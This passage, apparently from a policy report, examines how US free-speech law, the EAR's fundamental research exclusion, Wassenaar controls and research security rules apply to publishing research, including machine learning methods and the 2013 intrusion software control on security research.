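### Bernstein, Junger and the question of code as speech

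The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. Courts are especially hostile to a "prior restraint", which stops speech before it happens, such as a rule that requires a licence to publish. The encryption rules gave several scholars reason to test whether this protection covers computer code.

Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, along with a mathematical paper about it and instructions in English. The State Department initially said he needed a licence for all three. After he sued in 1995, it conceded that the paper did not need one. He won in the trial court, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one.

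The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer directly, without conveying anything to a person. It said it was regulating what the software did, regardless of the ideas the author meant to convey. Fletcher, writing for the majority, answered that people write source code partly for other people to read, that cryptographers use it much as mathematicians use equations, and that some "direct functionality" did not remove its protection as speech. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented, arguing that exporting encryption code is closer to conduct than to speech because most people who obtain it want to use it, not discuss it. He added that Bernstein might still have a good claim about his own academic work but could not challenge the rules as a whole.

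The holding was narrower than the slogan "code is speech". The majority objected to a licensing system that applied directly to scientific expression, gave officials almost unlimited discretion and lacked procedural safeguards. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide but could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants who were refused a licence could not go to court. The panel said that much software is surely not expressive, and it expressed no view on object code.

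That opinion is no longer law, because Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, withdrew it on 30 September 1999 and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and the case went back to the trial court. McCullagh (2003) reports in *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly* that the case ended in October 2003, after a government lawyer said that officials would not use the remaining rules to prosecute cryptographers doing legitimate research. The judge left Bernstein free to return if there was a serious threat of enforcement. Bernstein got most of what he wanted in practice, but he did not get a binding appellate decision.

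Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and that ruling still stands. The code's function would matter when a court weighed the restriction under intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show an important interest, a real harm and a rule that would directly reduce that harm. Chief Judge Martin's opinion accepted that national security can outweigh protected speech, but found that the record did not settle whether it did here. The Sixth Circuit did not apply the standard itself and never ruled on whether the export controls were constitutional. It sent the case back so that the trial court could first decide whether Junger was entitled to challenge the export rules as a whole after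 they had been relaxed.

### The litigation over firearm files

In 2018 New Jersey went further than the federal rule by making it a crime to distribute digital instructions that may be used to program a 3D printer to make a firearm or its components. The ban covers distribution to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed manufacturer. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, argued that the law violated their freedom of speech.

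In February 2026, the Third Circuit ruled against the plaintiffs in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Writing for the court, Judge Krause (2026) held that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. Anyone claiming protection must show how the particular use of the code communicates ideas, and courts should consider the kind of code, who is communicating with whom, and why. Krause compared the problem with earlier cases in which courts treated an aeronautical chart as a product, like a compass, but a book about mushrooms as expression.

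The court dismissed the case because the complaint listed many file types without explaining what they did or which of them the law covered, and the plaintiffs had turned down a chance to add these details. It did not decide that files for printing guns are outside the First Amendment, but it did reject the plaintiffs' claim that the law was too vague. Its reasoning is useful to anyone drafting a similar control: a law that names a type of file and a function gives people fair notice, even if some files are hard to classify.

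Krause also described a case that helps the government more than *Junger* does. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that code for unlocking encrypted DVDs was speech when one programmer shared it with another, but still upheld the federal law against distributing it, because the law targeted the code's capacity to make a computer decrypt a disc.

Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers all communicative code or only code with further signs of expression, and says that the appeals courts now disagree on this. New Jersey at first waived its right to respond. The court asked for a response in September, and the state filed one on 25 November, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). As of early December 2026, the court had not decided whether to hear the case.

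### Restricted Data and *The Progressive*

Nuclear information is subject to much stricter control. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "Restricted Data" as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has removed the data from the category. Such data is often called "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment it is created, without an official having to classify it. Even a physicist with no clearance and no government funding can create Restricted Data through independent work, and the data remains restricted after it is published.

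In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used public sources and interviews, without access to classified documents. The magazine argued that the article would help readers judge the secrecy that shielded weapons policy from debate. The government replied that the information Morland had assembled was Restricted Data, whatever its sources, and that the article could help other countries build the bomb.

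Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction in March 1979. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop the weapon faster. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court had allowed newspapers to print a secret history of the Vietnam War. That case involved historical material and no specific statute, whereas Congress had authorised injunctions against disclosing Restricted Data.

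The appeals court heard arguments in September. A few days later, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, containing much of the information in Morland's article. The government dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article in November. No appeals court ruled on the injunction or on whether "born secret" is constitutional when applied to a private author. The case shows that a trial judge can stop a technical publication for six months, but that an injunction achieves little once other people can work out the same information.

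### What a ban on publishing research would face

These cases all leave room for some restrictions on publishing unclassified research, but none gives the government a general power to stop it. The legal position differs for ideas, code and weights.

A training method described in words and equations has the strongest claim to protection. Fletcher thought that a licence requirement for mathematicians' equations would plainly face scrutiny as a prior restraint, and that Bernstein's English instructions were, if anything, closer to the core of the First Amendment than his code. *Junger* and the firearm-file ruling both concern code, so they do not weaken that claim. A paper that other researchers read, test and dispute looks much more like the book than the aeronautical chart, though the government could argue that a sufficiently detailed method is a tool, as the chart was.

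If judges followed the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion, a licensing system would also need clear criteria, short deadlines and prompt access to a court. The opinion drew these requirements from Supreme Court decisions about censorship. Such a system would fit awkwardly in the EAR because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action, although people can still bring constitutional claims.

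The government could instead ask a court to block a particular paper on national security grounds. Under the test Fletcher quoted from the Pentagon Papers case, it would have to prove that publication will "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In *Bernstein* the government did not claim to meet this test. It probably couldn't meet it for a paper on training efficiency either, since any disaster would depend on what other people later built. Warren's ruling is the best precedent for a looser standard, because he accepted that speeding up the development of a weapon was reason enough to block publication. But he relied on a statute that covers only nuclear information. Congress could pass a similar law for parts of machine learning. Courts would then have to decide whether such a law can justify blocking publication, a question they avoided because of Hansen's letter.

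The Sixth Circuit protects source code, subject to a balancing of interests, while the Third Circuit first requires the code's author to show an expressive use. A researcher who publishes code so that others can reproduce an experiment could probably meet that requirement.

The status of model weights is the least certain. Nobody can read billions of numbers the way they read a program, and most people who download weights want to run the model, so the government would argue that weights are functional. A developer could reply that researchers study weights to learn how models work and publish them so that others can check results. No court in these cases considered that argument.

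## Deciding whether information comes from fundamental research

Most research stays unpublished for months or years. A doctoral student's unfinished code is not "published" under section 734.7, and neither is a result that a group has discussed but not written up. Section 734.8 covers this stage by placing technology or software outside the EAR if it "arises during, or results from, fundamental research" and the researchers intend to publish it.

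### The four questions in section 734.8

An officer can apply the section by asking four questions:

1. Is the work research in science, engineering or mathematics?
2. Do researchers ordinarily publish such results and share them broadly?
3. Have these researchers accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons?
4. Do they intend to publish this particular technology or software?

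The answers have to be yes, yes, no and yes.

The first question is usually easy to answer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) copied its 2015 draft definition from NSDD-189, which refers to "basic and applied research". BIS dropped those words from the final rule in 2016 because sorting research into basic and applied would not change the result. Applied research still qualifies, so work on cheaper ways to train a model can qualify as readily as theoretical work. BIS added mathematics at the suggestion of one of its technical advisory committees. It also added software after 32 commenters objected that the draft covered only technology, although researchers often express their findings in code.

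The second question is about the kind of research, which BIS does not say how broadly to define. Machine learning researchers ordinarily publish, but the companies that train the most capable models often keep their training methods secret. A study of such methods might not qualify if the officer compared it only with similar work at those companies. Comparing it with machine learning research in general fits BIS's reasoning better, since BIS described the core of the definition as research that people will publish and share without restriction. A company that publishes its methods should not lose the exclusion because its rivals keep theirs secret.

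To answer the third question, the officer can check contracts, grant terms and company policies. BIS considered the phrase "non-proprietary research", but twenty commenters objected to it, mostly because they found it vague. The wording about accepted restrictions came from the commenters.

On the fourth question, section 734.8 treats researchers as intending to publish to the extent that they are free to do so without restriction. This probably covers know-how that a laboratory's researchers would happily publish but may never write up, such as which settings make a training run unstable. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication counts as fundamental whether or not a journal accepts it.

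The four questions do not cover the content of the research or the harm it could do. Open research on making AI systems better at breaking into computers can therefore qualify as fundamental research, and if it does, it is not subject to the EAR. A seed company's secret study of crop yields cannot qualify, so it is subject to the EAR, although it will probably be EAR99 and need no licence for most destinations.

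It also doesn't matter who employs the researchers. A company laboratory whose staff may publish freely is in the same position as a university department. In 2016 BIS merged the section's separate provisions for universities, federal agencies and businesses. Eleven commenters asked it to keep a sentence presuming that university research is fundamental. BIS replied that the presumption still exists but doesn't affect a technology's legal status, and moved it to the FAQs.

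### Reviews before publication

Sponsors and employers often want to read a paper before it is published. The following table shows which of these reviews are compatible with the exclusion and which make it unavailable.

| Term or practice | Effect on the exclusion |
|---|---|
| A review solely to protect patent rights, with only a temporary delay | None |
| A sponsor's review solely to catch confidential information that it supplied | None |
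| A federal agency's review of its own scientists' work, under its own system | None |
| A US government review that the researchers chose to undergo | None, if they release the work consistently with the review |
| A sponsor's right to refuse publication | The exclusion does not apply until the restriction ends |
| A government funder's right to refuse publication, or its limits on who may take part or see the work early | The exclusion does not apply until the researchers have satisfied the controls and are free to publish |
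| A general reminder that export laws apply, or that the government may classify the work | None |

The word "solely" is important in the first two rows. A sponsor may ask researchers to remove a trade secret it gave them, but if it can also make them remove an unwelcome finding, they are no longer free to publish.

The last two rows concern government-funded work, where NSDD-189 was supposed to make classification the only means of control. One commenter on the 2015 draft told BIS that the government could restrict such research only by classifying it. In the final rule, BIS rejected the comment as "incorrect" and said that the EAR give it authority to control unclassified technology too. Under the directive's exception for statutes, government-funded work that does not meet the criteria of section 734.8 remains subject to the EAR, whether or not it is classified.

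### Controlled inputs and withheld results

The exclusion covers the results of fundamental research but not all of its inputs. Suppose a chipmaker gives a university group confidential design data for a listed chip to help it write faster training software for that chip. The software and the resulting paper can be outside the EAR, but the design data remain controlled, and a foreign student may need a licence to see them. Six commenters thought that BIS's draft note on inputs arbitrarily narrowed fundamental research. BIS shortened the note but kept the principle, since otherwise a company could remove controls from any confidential information by sharing it with a university researcher.

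The fundamental research exclusion does not cover physical objects. Two commenters asked BIS to exclude commodities that result from fundamental research, and BIS refused because the policy behind the exclusion applies only to technology and software. A laboratory may therefore need a licence to mail a prototype abroad, even if it can freely discuss the paper that describes the prototype.

A result can also lose the exclusion. Under a note to section 734.8, it becomes subject to the EAR once a researcher, university or company decides to keep it restricted or proprietary. The note does not suggest that earlier conversations become violations. Conversely, results that researchers had agreed to withhold qualify for the exclusion once all the restrictions have expired or been removed.

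### Four cases

The cheaper training method can illustrate how the section works for different owners.

In the first case, a university group that includes students from China and India discovers the method under a federal grant that leaves it free to publish. Its members can explain the method to each other, share the code they plan to release and send drafts abroad without a licence under the EAR. The officer still has to check any confidential material that a company has lent the group, and other laws, such as Treasury Department sanctions, have their own rules.

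In the second case, a company pays for the same work under a contract with the university that requires the company's approval before publication. The exclusion does not apply, even if the company has never refused approval and the professor is confident that it won't. If the company approves the paper without conditions, its contents qualify from then on. The university could have avoided the problem by offering the company 60 days to check the paper for the company's own confidential information and patentable inventions, with no power to refuse publication.

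In the third case, a company's own researchers finish a paper in January and the company schedules publication for July. Whether the research counts as fundamental depends on the reason for the delay. If the company is filing a patent, section 734.8 expressly allows the delay. If the authors are repeating an experiment or waiting for a conference, nobody has restricted them. BIS's 2015 draft required freedom to publish without restriction "or delay", but BIS removed "or delay" after a commenter pointed out that papers are often delayed for reasons unrelated to their sensitivity.

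However, the company may be holding the paper back so that competitors cannot use the method before the company's next model comes out. It could argue that it has always intended to publish and that BIS no longer forbids delay. But the researchers are not free to publish before July, and the reason is proprietary, so the exclusion probably does not apply until then. In the meantime, explaining the method to a foreign colleague in the next office is a release of technology subject to the EAR. The release will usually need no licence, because no entry on the control list covers such a method, but the company has to check.

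In the fourth case, the company never intends to release the method, so the method fails the fourth question even if the same team publishes most of its other work. The officer then moves on to the control list.

As under section 734.7, the method stays controlled if it is kept secret but would no longer be controlled if it were published. This makes sense only if, as the Corson panel held, a country gains more from open research than its rivals do.

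### Wassenaar's exemption for basic scientific research

Most of the other countries with similar control lists use a different test. The General Technology Note in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) exempts "basic scientific research" from controls on technology. The list defines this as experimental or theoretical work undertaken principally to learn about the fundamental principles of phenomena or observable facts, and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". The test does not depend on whether the researchers plan to publish, so a company's secret theoretical study of why neural networks learn could qualify, although it would fail the American test. An openly published project to cut training costs would probably not qualify, because it has a practical aim. The exemption does not cover software,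 because Wassenaar's separate note on software exempts what is already public but does not mention basic research.

The European Union's regulation uses the same definition. *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), the European Commission's non-binding guidance for research organisations, suggests two ways to judge whether a result counts as basic research. The first is the Technology Readiness Level, a nine-level scale that NASA devised to describe how close a technology is to use. Results from levels 1 and 2, where researchers work out principles and concepts, generally count as basic. Results from levels 3 and 4 need a case-by-case decision, and those above level 4 do not count. The second is industry funding, which the Commission treats as a sign, though not as proof, that the work may be heading towards a product.

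The Commission is also much stricter about publication. The exemption for public information covers only what is already public, so a plan to publish is not enough, and releasing controlled technology without a licence could itself be a violation. In the Commission's example, a researcher wants an American journal to publish an article containing controlled technology for developing signal analysers. The Commission advises the researcher to contact the national authority, which might agree to changes, omissions or limits on who can read the sensitive parts. If none of these works, the researcher needs a licence. Under the EAR, an American author with the same article and no restrictions would need no permission.

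The European approach appeals to anyone who wants to control valuable research, because scientists cannot escape it just by deciding to publish. But an officer must judge what the work is principally for, which is much harder than reading a publication clause in a contract. The Commission concedes that the definition is difficult to apply because it has stayed the same while research has changed. Machine learning adds to the difficulty, because a paper explaining why some training runs waste computation may also show readers how to avoid the waste, and its authors may have wanted to do both from the start.

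### The prosecution of J. Reece Roth

The American test is fairly clear as written, but researchers have to notice when they have agreed to a restriction. The best-known academic prosecuted over restricted research is J. Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee. He was charged under the Arms Export Control Act and the State Department's arms regulations, the ITAR, not under the EAR. The ITAR have their own exclusion for fundamental research at American universities, which also does not apply if the researchers accept limits on publication or on access to the work.

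The project began outside the university, at a small Knoxville company called Atmospheric Glow Technologies. In *Government's Trial Brief*, Dedrick, Theodore and Mackie describe two Air Force contracts that the company held between May 2004 and June 2007. The contracts were to design plasma actuators, which use ionised gas to change the flow of air over a wing, as flight controls for a small unmanned aircraft. Roth was a consultant on the project, and his campus laboratory did part of the work. He let graduate students from China and Iran work with restricted data, and in 2006 he took project material on a trip to China after the university's export control officer had warned him against it.

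A jury convicted Roth in 2008 of conspiracy, wire fraud and exporting defense articles and services without a licence. He received 48 months in prison and two years of supervised release, according to the Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. Judge Martin (2011), in *USA v. John Roth, et al*, upheld the convictions for the Sixth Circuit, eleven years after writing the *Junger* opinion on source code. According to the summary in FindLaw's *US v. Roth* (2011), the court treated the data as defense articles because the project's final objective was to put the actuators into military drones, even though Roth's laboratory was still at the research stage. The court also approved the trial judge's instruction on wilfulness, which required the government to prove that Roth knew his conduct was unlawful but not that he knew the items were on the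 munitions list.

Roth had received a direct warning, so his case is weak evidence that honest researchers risk prison. It better illustrates how a restriction can reach a campus. The Air Force imposed its terms on a company, the company brought in a professor, and the professor ran the work in a laboratory where foreign students normally had access to everything.

### Restrictive clauses and university compliance

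Two university associations, the Association of American Universities (AAU) and COGR, studied how often sponsors proposed such terms. For *Restrictions on Research Awards* (2004), 20 universities recorded the troublesome clauses they encountered over six months and reported 138. Typical clauses required a sponsor's approval before publication or limited the participation of foreign nationals. A follow-up in 2007 and 2008 found that the problem persisted. The universities took part voluntarily and recorded only problems, not all the awards they received, so the count is weak evidence of the share of research affected. It does show that universities regularly encountered restrictions on unclassified work two decades after NSDD-189.

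A university that receives such a clause can negotiate, refuse the money, or accept the restriction and lose the exclusion. Accepting is lawful, but the university then has to control who sees the work. A project can also change status later. COGR (2025) reminds university technology-transfer offices, which license inventions to companies, to watch for the point at which open research turns into proprietary development or commercialisation.

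The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has examined whether universities manage this well. For a 2006 report it visited 13 universities. Officials there generally said that their universities did almost only fundamental research and so had little need for export controls. The GAO criticised the Commerce and State Departments for not assessing whether the officials were right. In 2020 it studied nine universities. Most had compliance policies by then, but the GAO found gaps in risk assessment, training, internal audits and compliance manuals. University officials complained that the two departments wrote their guidance mainly for industry and explained too little about fundamental research.

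Neither report used a representative sample or measured how much controlled technology universities had released. But they suggest that the problem lies less in the definition than in applying it day to day. Because the exclusion covers nearly everything a university does, its staff get little practice in recognising the exceptions.

### The case for narrowing the exclusion, and the reply

The case for narrowing the exclusion rests mainly on China, which is a much stronger scientific competitor than the Soviet Union, the country the Corson panel had in mind. Some Chinese universities do military research, and the Chinese government runs programmes to recruit scientists who work abroad. If American researchers work with those universities on subjects close to military use, the old judgement that very little leaks from campuses may no longer hold.

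Mayer Brown traces the official shift to National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which President Donald Trump issued on 14 January 2021, in the last week of his first term. Its stated aims were to keep research open, protect "intellectual capital" and discourage the misappropriation of research. President Joe Biden's administration kept the memorandum and issued guidance directing agencies to collect more information from universities and require them to run research security programmes. NSPM-33 changed what universities must disclose and how they must organise themselves, but left section 734.8 unchanged.

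The House Select Committee on China went further in a series of reports. *CCP on the Quad* (September 2024) and *Joint Institutes, Divided Loyalties* (September 2025) argued that China's military benefits from research partnerships with American universities, and *Containment Breach* (December 2025) criticised research security at the Department of Energy. In February 2026 the chairmen of two congressional committees wrote to NASA and the FBI about a Stanford professor who held a position at a Chinese research centre on the Entity List. They counted about 58 papers the professor had co-authored that acknowledged Energy Department support, 31 of them with that centre.

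Such figures show that federally funded scientists have worked closely with institutions that the government considers dangerous, but not what those institutions gained. Anyone can read a published paper, so China learns no more from one with a Chinese co-author than it would from the same paper written by Americans alone. The co-author may have learned more from the collaboration itself, such as the practical know-how that worried the Corson panel, but counting papers doesn't measure that.

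The best-known reply to the case for restrictions is *Fundamental Research Security* (2019), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) commissioned from JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government. JASON accepted that some foreign governments had behaved improperly but found the scale of the problem poorly defined. It argued that universities and agencies could treat many of the cases, such as undisclosed foreign jobs and funding, as breaches of research integrity. It supported NSDD-189 and thought that the benefits of openness and foreign talent weighed against restricting particular areas of fundamental research. A second JASON report for the NSF, *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024), again advised against restrictions on whole fields and favored judging sensitivity project by project.

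Universities object on more practical grounds. AAU's *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference*, updated in February 2026, lists the measures that universities and agencies had already taken and warns Congress against new rules that would be duplicative, unnecessary or counterproductive. AAU represents the institutions that would have to follow such rules, so its judgement of what is unnecessary deserves some caution. But the critics' own evidence is about partners, money and undisclosed ties, so it supports rules on those things better than it supports a narrower definition of fundamental research, which would also restrict work with no troubling partner.

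### What the government has enacted and what it has proposed

Congress and the agencies have mostly regulated partners and money. As of 17 August 2026, BIS had not changed section 734.8 since 2016.

The BIOSECURE Act stops federal agencies from buying equipment and services from certain foreign biotechnology companies, and stops contractors and grant recipients from using either in federal work. Existing contracts are exempt for five years. Trump signed the act on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defense authorisation law (Gruenspecht, Beck and Cox, 2026, *New Biotech Nat'l Security Controls May Have Blunted Impact*). An older provision, section 1286 of the defense authorisation law for fiscal 2019, requires the Pentagon to publish lists of foreign institutions and talent programmes that it considers a problem. Agencies now use those lists when deciding on grants.

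The Pentagon has tightened its grant rules without a new statute. Northwestern University's *Department of Defense Issues Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research* warns its researchers about rules that took effect on 9 March 2026. Scientists may be ineligible for funding, or may have to take steps to reduce the risk, if they have collaborated or published within the past five years with an organisation on an expanded group of US lists. Equipment from some foreign organisations may also be prohibited. Because the rules cover the past five years, a scientist can face consequences for a collaboration that required no export licence at the time. *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the Pentagon had told 30 universities to review their ties with foreign institutions or risk losing federal funding, and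 that institutions were cutting ties in response.

The NSF has announced a similar policy for fiscal 2027. Its *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, a letter of 8 July 2026, would bar senior staff on a funded project from collaborating on it with organisations on specified US restricted-party lists, or with their employees. During the award, senior staff also could not hold a position with such an organisation or receive research support from it. They and their universities would have to certify compliance when they apply. The NSF had relied on reducing the risk in individual projects, but concluded that this was not sufficient for these organisations.

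Two other bills were still proposals when Mayer Brown wrote in March 2026. The Protecting American Research and Talent Act, introduced in both houses in September 2025, would bar federal money for fundamental research in collaboration with a broad group of foreign institutions, including any Chinese university that supports national defense. The DETERRENT Act would make universities disclose more foreign gifts and contracts. An amendment that Congress left out of the 2025 defense law would have gone further. It would have required universities to track researchers who left after working on certain Pentagon-funded projects, and to report any later work with designated foreign organisations to the Commerce Department. The amendment would have covered research relating to items under dual-use export controls.

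The new grant conditions may still affect the exclusion indirectly. Section 734.8 gives limits on the participation of foreigners "or other categories of persons" as an example of a specific national security control. A ban on working with employees of listed organisations arguably fits this example. If so, a university keeps the exclusion if it obeys the ban and remains free to publish, but may lose both the grant and the exclusion if it breaks the ban.

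These conditions have little effect on a company that pays for its own machine learning research. Such a company has no federal grant to lose, and BIS still applies the four questions to its work as it did in 2016. If the company's researchers are free to publish a training method, and intend to, the method is outside the EAR no matter how powerful the models it helps to train.

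## How a 2013 control on intrusion software came to cover security research

Computer security researchers look for flaws in software so that its makers can fix them. They often keep a flaw secret until it is fixed, and sometimes permanently, because attackers could exploit it. The EAR's exclusions for published work and fundamental research cover work kept secret in this way only if the researcher intends to publish it eventually. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on a control aimed at commercial spyware, but its wording also covered some of the information that researchers share with each other in confidence. BIS proposed a US version of the control in May 2015 and withdrew it in July, after researchers and companies raised concerns in hundreds of comments.

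### Spyware sales to repressive governments

Commercial spyware lets a government take over someone's phone or computer and collect passwords, screenshots, chats and microphone recordings. After the Arab revolutions of 2011, archives from the fallen governments showed that Western companies had been selling them surveillance technology, as Collin Anderson recounted in *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce on Implementation of 2013 Wassenaar* (2015). Anderson, a computer scientist, submitted the comments jointly with five organisations, including Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). FinFisher, from the Gamma group, and the Remote Control System, from the Italian company Hacking Team, became notorious. Bahrain, Ethiopia and Morocco were accused of using such products against democracy activists, including some in the United States.

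France and Britain proposed export controls on these systems, and Wassenaar's 41 members adopted two. One covers equipment for monitoring the traffic of a national network, and it is fairly narrow because a product must perform every function in the definition. The other covers products and knowledge connected with "intrusion software", and most of the later dispute was about it. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who advised the US government on reforming this control, called its intent "noble" in The Parallax's *Uncertain future for Wassenaar 'cyberweapons' agreement under Trump*, but said it had unintentionally prevented defenders from exchanging important information.

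### The 2013 definition and its two layers

BIS copied the Wassenaar definition into its proposed rule, which appeared in the Federal Register (2015). To count as intrusion software, a program must first have a certain purpose. Its makers must have specially designed or modified it either to escape "monitoring tools", such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat a device's "protective countermeasures". It must also do at least one of two things:

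- extract data from the device, or change system or user data;
- change the "standard execution path" of a program so that it runs instructions from outside.

The definition leaves out debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software and programs for tracking lost devices.

The control has two parts, neither of which covers intrusion software itself. The first covers systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. In a commercial spyware package, the intrusion software is the program hidden on the target's phone, and the controlled product is the console that the police or intelligence service uses to build that program, send it and give it commands. The second part covers technology "required" for the development of intrusion software.

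If the list had covered intrusion software itself, a traveller with an infected phone would have carried a controlled item across the border, and antivirus companies would have needed licences to send each other virus samples. The drafters seem to have tried to keep the second layer small, since this entry covers only development, whereas Wassenaar's technology entries usually cover development, production or use.

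### Why the technology layer reached exploit research

A vulnerability is a flaw that weakens a program's security, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. Suppose a program reserves space for a 100-character name but does not check how much a user types. A longer entry spills into neighbouring memory, where it can overwrite the address of the instruction the program will run next. An attacker can then make the program jump to instructions the attacker has chosen. Modern systems resist this partly by placing code at random locations in memory, so the attacker doesn't know which address to write. A working exploit has to get around this protection, for example by first making the program reveal an address.

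Such an exploit fits the definition of intrusion software because it defeats a protective countermeasure (the Wassenaar text gives this kind of randomisation as an example) and makes the program run instructions from outside. The definition does not require harm, so it covers even an exploit that only makes the vulnerable program open the Windows Calculator. Bratus (2015), a computer scientist at Dartmouth College who commented on the BIS proposal, pointed out that researchers traditionally prove a flaw in Windows this way.

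The exploit itself is uncontrolled, but the second layer covers an explanation of how to get around the randomisation and make the exploit work every time, because that explanation is technology for developing intrusion software. Researchers routinely produce this knowledge, since a software company may not take a flaw seriously until someone proves that an attacker can use it. *Adding exploits to Wassenaar was a mistake if you care about security*, a May 2015 blog post by a researcher living in Switzerland, points out that to be sure of a finding, the researcher must build something reliable enough to be dangerous.

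The word "required" did little to narrow the control on intrusion software. It narrows the control in BIS's 400 MHz example because there is a threshold to reach, but the definition of intrusion software has no threshold. That definition describes what exploits ordinarily do, and the knowledge "peculiarly responsible" for an exploit doing those things is often the main finding of the research.

The second layer also differs from the usual technology entry on the control list, which covers know-how for items that are themselves listed. It controls knowledge of how to make intrusion software, even though the drafters had good reason to leave the software itself off the list.

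The definition also fits exploits poorly. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, note that attackers can exploit many flaws, especially in websites, without getting a program to run outside instructions, though some of these exploits would still meet the condition about extracting data. They also found the phrase "externally provided instructions" almost impossible to apply to flaws in a program's logic. Ten months before BIS published its proposal, Bratus, Locasto and Shubina (2014) had warned that the definition endangered security research and defence.

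### The BIS proposal of 20 May 2015

BIS proposed to require a licence to export the newly controlled items to every country except Canada. Almost the only exceptions would be some for exports to or on behalf of the US government. The exception for mass-market software would not apply, and a company would need a licence to send a controlled tool to its own foreign office.

The proposal set out how officials would decide on applications. They would look favorably on exports to:

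- US companies and their subsidiaries outside certain countries of concern;
- "foreign commercial partners" in a group of friendly countries;
- the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

They would consider other applications case by case, taking human rights into account, but would presumptively deny a licence for anything that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A rootkit is, roughly, software that hides deep inside a system, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw still unknown to the software's maker. BIS defined neither term. It could also ask applicants for the source code that performed the controlled functions.

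BIS caused particular alarm by writing that the controlled technology would include "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers" and of other devices that can connect to a network. The word "proprietary" was consistent with the rest of the EAR, which already excluded research that researchers were free to publish and intended to publish. But much security research is confidential at some stage. Companies test their own products in private, and outside researchers often sign confidentiality agreements to get access to a device. Bratus told BIS that without such an agreement his group could not have studied the security of "smart grid" devices, which help run electricity networks.

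BIS said it published a draft first because it did not know what impact the rule would have. It asked companies how many more licences they would need, and whether the rule would harm legitimate research or their ability to protect their networks. Most of the affected products contained encryption and were already controlled for that reason, so BIS expected to issue broad licences to replace the encryption exception they would lose.

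### Privately warning a foreign vendor

A hypothetical case shows how the rule would have worked. A researcher in the United States finds a flaw in software made by a German company. She writes an exploit to prove that the flaw is serious, and explains in writing how the exploit defeats the software's protections and how to make it reliable. She wants to send the exploit and the explanation to the company (the "vendor").

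BIS addressed such cases in an FAQ, which Bratus quotes in his comment. The answers apply to this researcher as follows.

| What the researcher does | Result under the proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Tells the vendor what the flaw is and what causes it | No licence needed |
| Sends the vendor the exploit code | No licence needed |
| Explains how to develop the exploit, with the understanding that the explanation will become public | No licence needed |
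| Gives the same explanation in confidence, with no plan to publish it | May need a licence |
| Posts everything on a public website | No licence needed |

Under the publication rule in section 734.7, the researcher could publish instructions for exploiting the flaw without permission, but might need permission to share them only with the company that could fix it. The rule suits security flaws poorly, because publishing the details before a fix exists can help attackers immediately.

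Researchers commonly tell the vendor first and publish later, and BIS accepted that planning to publish would keep the explanation to the vendor outside the EAR. The licence requirement therefore mattered mainly when the details would never be published, a narrower problem than many critics suggested. Bratus gave the example of industrial control systems. Their owners may be unable to install a fix quickly, so publishing the technique would leave them exposed.

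If the researcher did need a licence, she could not count on favorable treatment. BIS defined a foreign commercial partner as a business bound by contract to a US company, which does not describe a vendor hearing from an independent researcher. She would also have to work out whether her explanation "supported" a zero-day capability. BIS said the presumption of denial was meant for delivery products that were offensive by design, but the proposed text applied it to "items", and the same licensing policy covered the technology for developing intrusion software. Bratus argued that a detailed account of a new flaw gives a reader the ability to exploit it.

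### The objections and BIS's answers

BIS's main defence was that critics had misread the proposal. It said the rule would control only information for developing intrusion software, such as how to make an exploit reliably defeat protections or how to prepare it for a delivery platform. Of that information, the rule would cover only what was not public and was peculiarly responsible for meeting the definition. It would not control exploits, malware samples, or information about how to find vulnerabilities or what causes them.

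Bratus's best reply was that researchers need the part BIS wanted to control. A vendor that receives only the exploit code has to rediscover how it works, and may block that one exploit while leaving the underlying weakness in place. He noted that vendors had several times rated a flaw as minor and later had to raise the rating as researchers explained more. BIS's distinction is also hard to apply, because the cause of a flaw, which anyone could discuss freely, often suggests how to exploit it.

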